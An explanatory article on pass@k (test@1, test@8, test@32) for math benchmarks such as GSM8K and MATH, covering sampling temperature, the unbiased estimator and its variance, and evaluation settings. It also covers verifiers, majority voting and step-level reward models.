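# Pass@k on Math Benchmarks: What Test@1, Test@8 and Test@32 Measure

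## Sampling a model several times on one math problem

Pass@k is the probability that a language model reaches the right answer to a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. In mathematics it is also called test@N, which *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) defines as the percentage of problems a model solves at least once in N guesses. Test@1, Test@8 and Test@32 are therefore pass@k at k = 1, 8 and 32.

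### GSM8K and MATH

Cobbe and colleagues published test@N together with a new benchmark, GSM8K. It has about 8,500 grade school word problems, roughly 1,000 of them reserved for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. OpenAI, which released the dataset, gave some of the problems to a small group of children aged nine to twelve, who scored 60%.

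MATH is harder. It contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. One of the easier problems is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones, and the answer is seven. Six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. The one who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Many later papers use MATH500, a subset of 500 test problems.

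On both benchmarks a program marks the final answer and ignores the working. For MATH it compares the model's boxed answer with the answer key, treating different formats of the same number, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as equal. This makes it practical to mark the thousands of attempts that pass@k requires, but errors in the key make the score less accurate. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, and one of the three sample problems printed in their paper has a wrong reference answer. Tina has 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The reference solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the total and gets 11, so every attempt that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong.

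### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes its solution one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every candidate token a score, z, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out the calculation, in which a number T, the temperature, divides the scores first:

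probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Suppose a model has written "Beth bakes 4" and the next token can be either a multiplication sign, with a score of 2, or a plus sign, with a score of 1 (the scores are invented). At T = 1 the model multiplies 73% of the time and adds 27% of the time. At T = 0.5 it multiplies 88% of the time and adds 12% of the time. At T = 0 it always takes the token with the highest score, so *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats that setting as deterministic.

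One wrongly sampled token can make the final answer wrong. If the model samples the plus sign, it calculates that Beth has six dozen cookies and that each person gets four and a half. Cobbe and colleagues attributed much of their models' failure to this problem, because a model that writes from left to right could not correct an early mistake. Newer models trained to reason at length sometimes stop and check their work, but *Adaptive Rectification Sampling for Test-Time Compute Scaling* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this behavior as spontaneous and hard to control.

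Even at temperature 0, answers vary in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services return different text for the same question at that setting. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Qwen3-32B ten times on 500 programming tasks at temperature 0, with nothing changed between runs, and the share it solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Hardware rounding and the way a server groups incoming requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the text diverges from there.

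### From one attempt to k attempts

A sample is one complete attempt at a problem. For a given model, prompt and temperature, each problem has some probability p that a sample is marked correct. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that p is fixed, though usually unknown, and that it depends on the model as well as the problem, so the same problem may have a higher p for another model.

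The formula for pass@k follows in two steps. One sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a benchmark of M problems with success probabilities p_1 to p_M, pass@k is the average of the M separate results:

pass@k = (1/M) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

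Researchers can't observe the p_i directly, so they estimate the score from a limited batch of samples, using a formula from 2021 work on code generation.

The derivation assumes independent attempts under fixed settings, a condition that *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, also states for its own repeated-attempt statistics. Samples can be nearly identical and still be independent. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) reports that models often produce near-copies of the same wrong program. A model that repeats one mistake in almost every sample has a low p on that problem, and the formula holds with that p. The curve looks too shallow only to someone who expected the benchmark's average p to apply to every problem. The common claim that real samples are correlated and the true curve is therefore shallower,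 which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also makes in a remark, therefore needs some care. Independence fails when attempts share something beyond the problem and the settings, for instance when the second attempt starts from the text of the first.

### An example with four problems

Take a benchmark of four problems, A to D, on which a model has success probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.02 and 0.

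| Problem | p | Test@1 | Test@8 | Test@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| B | 0.3 | 30% | 94.2% | over 99.9% |
| C | 0.02 | 2% | 14.9% | 47.6% |
| D | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 30.5% | 52.3% | 61.9% |

Going from one sample to eight adds 21.8 points to the average, of which 16.1 come from B, 3.2 from C and 2.5 from A. The model could already solve B but failed on most tries. Going from 8 samples to 32 adds another 9.6 points, of which 8.2 come from C. With 32 samples, the model almost always solves A and B, but C still has about an even chance of going unsolved. Raising the chance of solving C to 95% would take 149 samples. The model never solves D, so the score cannot exceed 75% for any k.

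The averaging over problems has to come last. Putting the overall success rate of 30.5% straight into the formula gives 94.6% at k = 8 instead of the correct 52.3%. Milletarì and Kundu warn against this shortcut in general terms. For pass@k, it always overstates the result unless all the problems have the same p.

A model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, so p is never exactly zero, and Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that unlimited samples would eventually solve every problem. In practice, "zero" means that p is too small for a correct answer to be likely within any affordable number of samples. Sometimes an apparent zero comes from a mistake in the answer key. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem on 128 GSM8K problems, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the larger of their two models, still fell short of 100% because one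 problem had an incorrect reference answer.

### What the three scores tell a reader

Test@1 is the average success rate of a single try, so it is the closest of the three to what a user gets from asking once. Test@8 and Test@32 measure how much more a model can solve with a modest number of retries, provided that somebody can recognise the right answer. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) gives an idea of how large these gaps are. It tested two small open models, before any further training, at temperature 1 on MATH500, 200 problems from GSM8K and 90 problems from the AIME, an invitational contest for strong American high-school students.

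| Model | Benchmark | Test@1 | Test@8 | Test@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 45.1% | 90.5% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 39.5% | 74.1% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME | 6.3% | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 43.4% | 90.9% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 26.1% | 58.7% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME | 1.1% | 6.2% | 13.3% |

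On GSM8K both models miss more than half of the problems on a single try, but eight tries recover most of those misses, so these problems are like B. The AIME problems are more like C and D, because after 32 samples the better model still has no correct answer to about seven in ten. The value of p also varies between problems. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the same 45.1% chance on every GSM8K problem, it would solve 99% of them within eight samples, but Cao and colleagues measured 90.5%. They compared answers as strings after some tidying, with no algebra to recognise equal expressions, so they probably marked some right answers in an unusual form as wrong.

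Researchers choose 8 and 32 as sampling budgets, and neither number has special mathematical significance. Both are powers of two, which suits tables that double k from one column to the next. Cao and colleagues report both, along with other values up to 256. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses at most 8 samples to balance coverage against the amount of computation. Tan and colleagues use at most 32 because they consider it enough to show the effect of extra samples. Cobbe and colleagues reported test@1 and test@100 instead.

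Cobbe and colleagues generated their test@1 samples at temperature 0 and their test@100 samples at 0.7 because they found these settings gave the best results for each metric. Changing the temperature changes the model's chance of solving each problem, so the two numbers do not lie on one pass@k curve. For example, in the programming experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% on single tries at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, on the same tasks and with the same surrounding software. A reader who compares Test@1 with Test@32 should first check that both used the same settings.

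### Scores that look like pass@k

Several other scores are computed from k samples per problem. The last column below shows each one calculated for problems A to D at k = 8.

| Score | What it measures | A to D, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k, test@k, coverage | chance that at least one of the k samples is correct | 52.3% |
| average accuracy over k runs | share of all samples that are correct | 30.5% |
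| majority vote at k | chance that the most frequent answer is correct | 26% if all wrong samples agree, 44% if no two do (ties count as misses) |
| best-of-k, best-of-N | chance that the sample a verifier scores highest is correct | 10.8% to 52.3%, depending on the verifier |
| pass^k | chance that all k samples are correct | 10.8% |

Average accuracy over several attempts estimates the same quantity as Test@1, with less noise. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) used average accuracy over 80 attempts per question as its reference for ranking 20 models on olympiad-style problems.

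Majority vote and best-of-k each choose one answer without access to the key. Pass@k on GSM8K and MATH instead counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct. As Brown and colleagues note, this presupposes an oracle that already has the correct answers, so pass@k is an upper limit on what any selection method can reach from the same samples. *HARP* (2024), a set of competition problems, reports 57.3% for a single sample. With 64 samples, pass@k is 85.7% and majority vote reaches 66.3%. Best-of-k depends on the verifier, a program or model that scores samples without the key. A perfect verifier would match pass@k, a random pick would match the single-sample score on average, and a verifier that always picked a wrong answer when one was available would score pass^k, the chance that all k samples are correct. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers on GSM8K and used them to pick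 one solution out of 100 samples.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. It suits customer service because each failure affects a customer. For a single problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, pass^k equals p^k, so it falls as k grows while pass@k rises. In one of *Bank-World*'s two settings, a model listed as Sol solved 80% of the 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts and 32% all eight times.

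The labels in published tables are not always reliable. Tan and colleagues head their columns "Pass@2" to "Pass@32", but the figures are accuracies of majority voting and best-of-N. On MATH500, for example, their best-of-N score with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct falls from 72.6% at N = 4 to 71.2% at N = 32. Pass@k cannot fall as samples are added, because a correct answer already in the batch stays there, but best-of-N can fall when extra samples mislead the verifier. Wang and colleagues make the opposite mistake, describing a pass@200 of 60.6% on a programming benchmark as a best-of-n score. *CAM-Bench* (2026), whose problems ask for proofs that a computer can check, uses "Pass@32" both for 32 separate samples and for a single run in which the model has up to 32 turns to repair its proof. Each repair turn builds on the one before, so the formula with a fixed p does not apply to that run.

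## 2021: estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

Most researchers estimate pass@k from a batch of samples with a method from program synthesis, where a computer writes a program and tests check it. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated line-by-line descriptions of C++ programs into code and reported a "success rate at B", the share of test examples for which the system found an accepted program within B trials. The system's first choice was accepted for about 25% of the programs, and 100 trials raised the share to 44.7%. These trials were not independent samples, because the search worked down a ranked list of candidates and used compiler errors to decide what to try next.

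*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied the measure to independent samples from a language model and called it pass@k. The model, Codex, wrote short Python functions for HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw exactly k samples per problem and count the problems with at least one success. Chen and colleagues avoided this because the result varies too much between evaluations of the same model. On one example problem in their paper, a Codex sample passes the tests with probability 0.005, so 100 samples would include a correct program only 39% of the time. They drew n = 200 samples per problem, reported pass@k only up to k = 100, and calculated the score from the number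 of correct samples.

### The estimator

Suppose that c of the n samples are correct. Pick k of the n at random, without picking any sample twice. There are C(n, k) possible sets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A set contains no correct answer only if all k of its members come from the n − c wrong samples, and there are C(n − c, k) such sets. The chance that a random set contains a success is therefore

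estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark score is the average of this estimate over all problems. When fewer than k samples are wrong, every set of k samples contains a correct one, so the estimate is 1. When k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the fraction of samples that are correct.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times, the average of the estimates would equal the true pass@k. The reason is that any k of the n samples are themselves k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the possible sets does not change that expected value. Chen and colleagues prove it with algebra. The number of correct samples equals i with probability C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), so the expected value of the failure term is

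Σ_i [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = (1 − p)^k · Σ_i C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−k−i) = (1 − p)^k

The first step works because C(n − i, k) · C(n, i) equals C(n, k) · C(n − k, i). Both products count the ways to divide n samples into i correct ones, k chosen failures and the rest. The last sum adds the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so it equals 1.

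The formula needs only a right-or-wrong mark for each sample, so mathematics papers can use it with an answer key in place of code tests. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), for example, uses it to evaluate diffusion language models, which fill in a text gradually instead of strictly from left to right. The estimator is undefined when a problem has fewer than k samples, as *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) points out. Any figure for such a k depends on an assumption about how the pass@k curve continues.

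### A worked example with 32 samples

If a model answers a problem correctly in 2 of 32 samples, its estimated Test@8 on that problem is 1 − C(30, 8) / C(32, 8) = 1 − (24/32) × (23/31) ≈ 0.444. Chen and colleagues published a short script that multiplies only the terms left after cancellation, because the full binomial coefficients are too big to handle accurately.

One shortcut is to replace p with c/n in the definition of pass@k. With c = 2, n = 32 and k = 8, this plug-in formula gives 1 − (1 − 2/32)^8 = 0.403. The table compares the two estimates for several values of c.

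| Correct samples out of 32 | Test@1 | Test@8, unbiased | Test@8, plug-in | Test@32, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 25.0% | 22.4% | 100% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 44.4% | 40.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 70.5% | 65.6% | 100% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 100% |

The last column contains only zeros and hundreds because, with exactly 32 samples per problem, there is only one set of 32 to pick. Test@32 therefore records only whether at least one sample was correct, so one lucky answer counts as much as 32 correct ones. The same samples give a much finer estimate of Test@8.

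### Why the plug-in formula is too low

Chen and colleagues explain that the plug-in formula amounts to drawing k samples from the batch with replacement. The same wrong answer can come up several times, and the repeats add no new chance of success.

The bias also shows up in the shape of the curve. Suppose the true p is 1/16, so the true Test@8 is 40.3%. A batch of 32 contains two correct samples on average, but some batches contain one and others three. The plug-in formula gives 22.4% for one and 54.5% for three, which average 38.5%, below the true value. Pass@k rises steeply with p at first and then flattens, so having one correct sample too few lowers the estimate by more than having one too many raises it. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* derives the bias in this way from Jensen's inequality, a general result about curved functions.

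On the batch with exactly two correct samples, the plug-in formula gives the correct value, 40.3%, while the unbiased estimator gives 44.4%. An unbiased estimator is correct on average, but it isn't always closer on a single batch. Over all possible batches of 32 at p = 1/16, the unbiased estimates average 40.3% and the plug-in estimates 37.0%.

The size of the bias depends on n. For the same problem, the plug-in formula gives 28.6% on average with 8 samples, 37.0% with 32 and 39.8% with 200. A team that drew more samples would report a higher Test@8 for an identical model. Chen and colleagues wanted an estimator that allows a fair comparison between papers with different n, and they found that some of the plug-in formula's bias remains even when n is more than five times k.

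### Noise from too few samples

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any single evaluation. The standard error measures how far it typically strays. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the estimate for one problem, and the standard error is its square root:

variance = Σ_{r=1..k} [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] · [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

The first bracket is the probability that two random sets of k samples from the same batch share exactly r samples. Overlapping sets tend to succeed or fail together, so averaging over them reduces noise less than averaging over separate sets would. For k = 1 the formula becomes the familiar p(1 − p)/n.

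For the problem with p = 1/16, the standard error of Test@8 is 49 percentage points with n = 8 and 22 with n = 32. Averaging over a benchmark of 30 such problems reduces it to 9.0 points with n = 8 and 4.1 with n = 32.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* uses 32 samples for k up to 16 with one model and 128 samples for k up to 32 with another, and recommends an n of two to four times k. The figures below apply the variance formula to that recommendation for Test@32 on a 30-problem contest, in the worst case, where every problem has a p of about 2%.

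| Samples per problem | Standard error of Test@32 | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.1 points | ±18 points |
| 64 | 5.9 points | ±12 points |
| 128 | 4.1 points | ±8 points |

Real benchmarks are less noisy than this, because many contest problems have a p near zero or high enough that 32 samples almost always succeed, and both kinds add little noise. Even so, the recommended n is enough to distinguish two curves that are far apart but may not be enough to detect a difference of three or four points.

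Because p is unknown, researchers put c/n into the variance formula. This fails when c is 0, because the estimated standard error is then also zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not show that p is zero. If none of 32 samples is correct, the upper 95% confidence limit for p is still almost 9%, and a p that high would make the true Test@8 about 53%. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) used the GSM8K data that Brown and colleagues released, which has 10,000 samples per problem. They found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 126 of the 127 problems in more than 20% of samples and the remaining one in 13 samples out of 10,000. A batch of 32 samples from that last problem would contain no correct answer 96% of the time.

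### Noise from too few problems

More samples make the score more accurate for the problems in the benchmark. They do not help with a different question, which is how well the model would do on other problems of the same type. If the benchmark is a random draw from a larger pool of problems, Milletarì and Kundu's result for the average success rate of M problems with n samples each is

variance = (τ² + average of p(1 − p)/n) / M

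where τ² is the variance of p across the pool. Increasing n shrinks only the second term, while increasing M shrinks both. The same reasoning applies to pass@k with each problem's own pass@k in place of p.

They illustrate this with 20 simulated tasks, with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 48.3%. Random variation in the attempts alone gave a standard error of 2.0 points, but the total standard error was 7.3 points because there were only 20 tasks. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, about a third of the total.

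AIME gives a rough idea of this effect, since each year's test set has 30 new problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, ten times each on the 2024 and 2025 problems. The model averaged 52.3% on the 2024 set and 39.0% on the 2025 set. Sampling noise in those averages is only about two points, so nearly all of the gap comes from the problems. The 2025 set may be harder, or the model may have seen some of the 2024 problems in training. Comparing two models on the same problems removes part of this error.

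### How much scores move between runs

On a 30-problem contest, one more correct answer raises Test@1 by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, using different random seeds so that every run produced new samples. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 points on AMC 2023, a 40-problem contest. They call these figures standard deviations, but the standard deviations they list elsewhere for AIME 2024, from ten runs per model, never exceed 8.9 points, so 15 is more likely the difference between a model's best and worst runs.

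The table shows some of the ten-run results on AIME 2024, with the standard deviation between single runs. The last three models all started from the first one and were trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Average Test@1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 6.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 7.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 6.6 |

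If DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had the same 28.7% chance of solving each problem, its scores would have a standard deviation of 8.3 points. The observed standard deviation is 4.8 points, which suggests that its chance of success on most problems is near 0 or 1, where results vary little between runs.

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on three benchmarks, including AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the test and found no statistically significant improvement over the starting model. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points held up across benchmarks. But if a researcher ran DeepScaleR and its starting model once each on AIME 2024, DeepScaleR would score lower about 15% of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Averaging ten runs makes the comparison much more reliable. For small benchmarks, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least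 ten and reporting the mean and standard deviation.

A larger benchmark reduces noise but does not eliminate it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 84.9% on the 500 problems of MATH500, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three runs. But on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model, the surrounding software and the temperature. They conclude that a reported gain of two or three points from single runs may be noise. They recommend averaging several runs and calculating beforehand how many are needed to detect a gain of the expected size.

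Recent mathematics papers partly follow this advice. *SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a reinforcement learning method, reports Pass@8 from 8 samples per problem, averaged over five runs. Since n equals k, each run gives a yes-or-no result per problem, and five runs leave a standard error of up to 4.1 points on AIME. For a fixed model, pooling all 40 samples in the estimator would give a less noisy Pass@8. SALT's method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's Pass@8 on AIME 2024 from 59.3% to 62.9%, a gain of about one problem that could easily be chance. The stronger evidence is that the method helped on most of the benchmarks, training sets and model sizes tested, by 2.4 points on average.

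### The settings behind a score

Singh and Singh define p as the success rate of the whole evaluation procedure, so changing the token limit or the program that reads the answer changes what p measures and can change its value. Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed how the developers of 21 open reasoning models had evaluated them on AIME 2024, then measured the effect of several evaluation settings.

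| Setting | Values in the survey | Measured effect on Test@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 0.7 | up to 15 points |
| Top-p | 0.8 to 1 | up to 8 points |
| Token limit per sample | 3,000 to 32,768 | lower scores when solutions are cut off |
| Prompt | not compared | lower scores without the chat format the model was trained on |
| Evaluation software, including the answer checker | at least seven packages, plus custom code | none for one model, 4.5 points for another on AIME 2024 |
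| Samples per question | 1 to 64 | much less noise from about 10 runs |

Top-p limits each random draw to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough to cover the stated share of the probability. The software comparison used only three runs per model, so part of the 4.5 points may be noise. The type of graphics processor also mattered, as the same model scored up to 8 points higher or lower on AIME 2024 across five computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. A reported pass@k should therefore come with all of these settings, the software version and the value of n. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend an answer checker that recognises equivalent expressions over one that compares strings.

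The best temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 gave the highest pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which improves the chance that at least one of many is correct but makes a single sample less likely to be. For two competing models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, they reported the best result from two or three temperatures. Choosing the best setting for each k shows the highest score each model reached, but the scores then come from different settings and, like Cobbe and colleagues' test@1 and test@100, do not lie on one curve.

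Papers often don't report n. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that n varies widely even among papers that all report pass@1, and that the evaluation of StarCoder, a code model, used 200 samples for open models but 20 for models behind a paid API. Both sample sizes give unbiased estimates, but those from 20 samples are noisier.

The value of n must also be the number of independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation code that instead sets n to the number of unit tests for a single program and c to the number that pass. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, although the model made one attempt and failed. On simulated data, this mistake produced scores of 96% to 98% when the correct estimates were 0% to 13%. The same error would occur in mathematics if someone counted the steps or sub-questions of one solution as separate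 samples.

### Test@1 at temperature zero

Papers use "Test@1" or "accuracy" for two different measurements. One is the average of c/n over random samples, which estimates the average p at that temperature. The other is the score of a single run at temperature 0, where repeated solutions differ only because of hardware effects.

Accuracy at temperature 0 and accuracy at temperature 1 can differ on any given problem. Suppose a problem has three possible first steps, and the first step decides whether the answer will be right. The model takes a wrong step with probability 40% and each of two correct steps with probability 30%. At temperature 0 it always takes the wrong step and scores 0%. At temperature 1 it solves the problem 60% of the time. If the 40% step were the only correct one, the model would score 100% at temperature 0 and 40% at temperature 1.

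Across a benchmark, these differences may cancel or add up. In programming experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0, a gap well within the noise. DeepSWE-preview, however, gained 11 points from temperature 1. On mathematics, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores. Lowering the temperature can therefore make results more repeatable, but may reduce accuracy.

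Repeating a run at temperature 0 does little to estimate the average p, because it mostly averages out hardware effects. The developers of the s1.1 models generated 64 solutions per question at temperature 0, while DeepSeek generated 64 at temperature 0.6 for its distilled models. Only DeepSeek's figures estimate how often a randomly sampled answer is right and can serve as the k = 1 point of a Test@8 or Test@32 curve at the same temperature.

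## From 2021: choosing one answer with a verifier on GSM8K and MATH

Someone who draws 100 samples without an answer key still has to choose one to return. In their 2021 experiments on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues used one language model, the generator, to write solutions and another, the verifier, to score them. They used test@100 to help decide how long to train the generator.

### Why the generator trained for only two epochs

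Both models started from GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020, mostly in versions with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers finetuned the generator, meaning they trained it further on a narrower set of texts, here the 7,500 GSM8K training problems with written solutions. One pass through these problems is an epoch. The solutions also contained annotations that let a calculator fill in the arithmetic at test time. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out full solutions and 5.2% when it gave only the final answer.

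Cobbe and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs, measuring test@1 at temperature 0 and test@100 at temperature 0.7. Test@1 rose almost steadily, while test@100 peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. They attribute the fall to overconfidence. A model trained repeatedly on the same solutions puts more of its probability on a few continuations, so its 100 samples include fewer different solutions.

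Test@1 can rise while test@100 falls. Suppose that early in training a model solves one problem with probability 0.5 per sample and another with probability 0.05. Its test@1 is 27.5% and its test@100 is 99.7%. After more training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.001. Test@1 rises to 45%, but test@100 drops to 54.8% because 100 samples now rarely include a right answer to the second problem.

A verifier can return a correct answer only if the batch contains one, and it needs varied solutions to learn from. The researchers therefore stopped training the generator after 2 epochs, when it had learned the basic skills but its solutions had not yet become too similar.

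### How the verifier works

The researchers drew 100 solutions to each training problem from the finetuned generator, about 750,000 in total. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number through a mistake also counted as correct.

The verifier starts as a copy of the generator, with two extra parameters that convert the model's output for one special token into a score. It trains for one epoch on the labelled solutions. After every token of a solution, it estimates the probability that the solution is correct, and training moves that estimate towards 1 or 0 depending on the label. It also continues to train on predicting the next token, which the researchers found improved its estimates.

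At test time the generator writes 100 solutions per problem at temperature 0.7, the verifier scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. In one test problem, three German Shepherds each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs each eat 3 kilograms, and the question is how much food they need in a week. The 6-billion-parameter model, answering once, left out the number of German Shepherds and got 49. The 175-billion-parameter model counted one dog of each breed and got 56. With a verifier choosing among 100 samples, the smaller model returned the right answer, 147.

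Cobbe and colleagues compared this token-by-token scoring with a verifier that gives one score at the end of the solution. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up more accurate. The single-score verifier soon began to overfit, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. They suggest that scoring every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout, while a single score makes it easier to memorise the right answers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, largely closed the gap between the two.

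On the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the finetuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, so adding the verifier improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in size. A verifier raised the larger model's accuracy from about 35% to 55%, according to figures quoted in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). On small training sets the verifier did not help, probably because it memorised the answers before it learned what correct reasoning looks like.

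### The peak near 400 samples

With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong solutions that get very high scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 500 wrong solutions scores higher than any right solution. The chance of having at least one of these is 18% among 100 wrong solutions and 55% among 400. Pass@k gains less from each extra sample, so at some point the new mistakes outnumber the newly solved problems.

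A vote among the best-scored solutions makes one such mistake less damaging. With 100 samples, a vote among the top 3 to 5 worked best, and with 3,200 samples, a vote among about the top 30 did. For most experiments, the researchers used 100 samples and chose the single top-scored solution, which gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

### Majority voting

Wang and colleagues dropped the verifier. Their method, self-consistency, takes a majority vote over the final answers of several samples and needs no training or labels. In their example, a model works out what someone earns by selling the eggs left over each day. Two of the three samples reach $18 by different routes, the third makes a mistake, and the vote returns $18.

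The method relies on wrong answers being more scattered than right ones. In Problem B from the earlier example, p = 0.3, so seven samples in ten are wrong. The right answer still wins the vote if the wrong answers are all different, but it usually loses if they are the same.

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, applied voting to MATH as well as GSM8K. They tested Minerva, a set of Google models given extra training on scientific papers and web pages with mathematics. The table combines results from both papers. The single answers were generated at temperature 0, and the votes use samples generated at 0.6 or 0.7.

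| Model | Benchmark | Single answer | Majority vote | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 40 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | GSM8K | 60.1% | 78.0% | 40 |
| Minerva, 540 billion | GSM8K | 58.8% | 78.5% | 40 |
| Minerva, 8 billion | MATH | 14.1% | 25.4% | 256 |
| Minerva, 62 billion | MATH | 27.6% | 43.4% | 256 |
| Minerva, 540 billion | MATH | 33.6% | 50.3% | 64 |

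Weak models gained less from voting. UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Minerva reached 97% of its best voting accuracy with 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K, so more samples added little.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole solution, adjusted for length. With this method, PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as with the plain vote. The model assigned almost equal probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, so the probabilities did little to distinguish them. The researchers offer this as a reason others had trained separate verifiers.

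### Verifiers that score each step

A verifier trained on final answers learns that a solution is wrong but not where it went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a verifier, called a process reward model, on the individual steps. OpenAI paid people to read solutions to MATH problems and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

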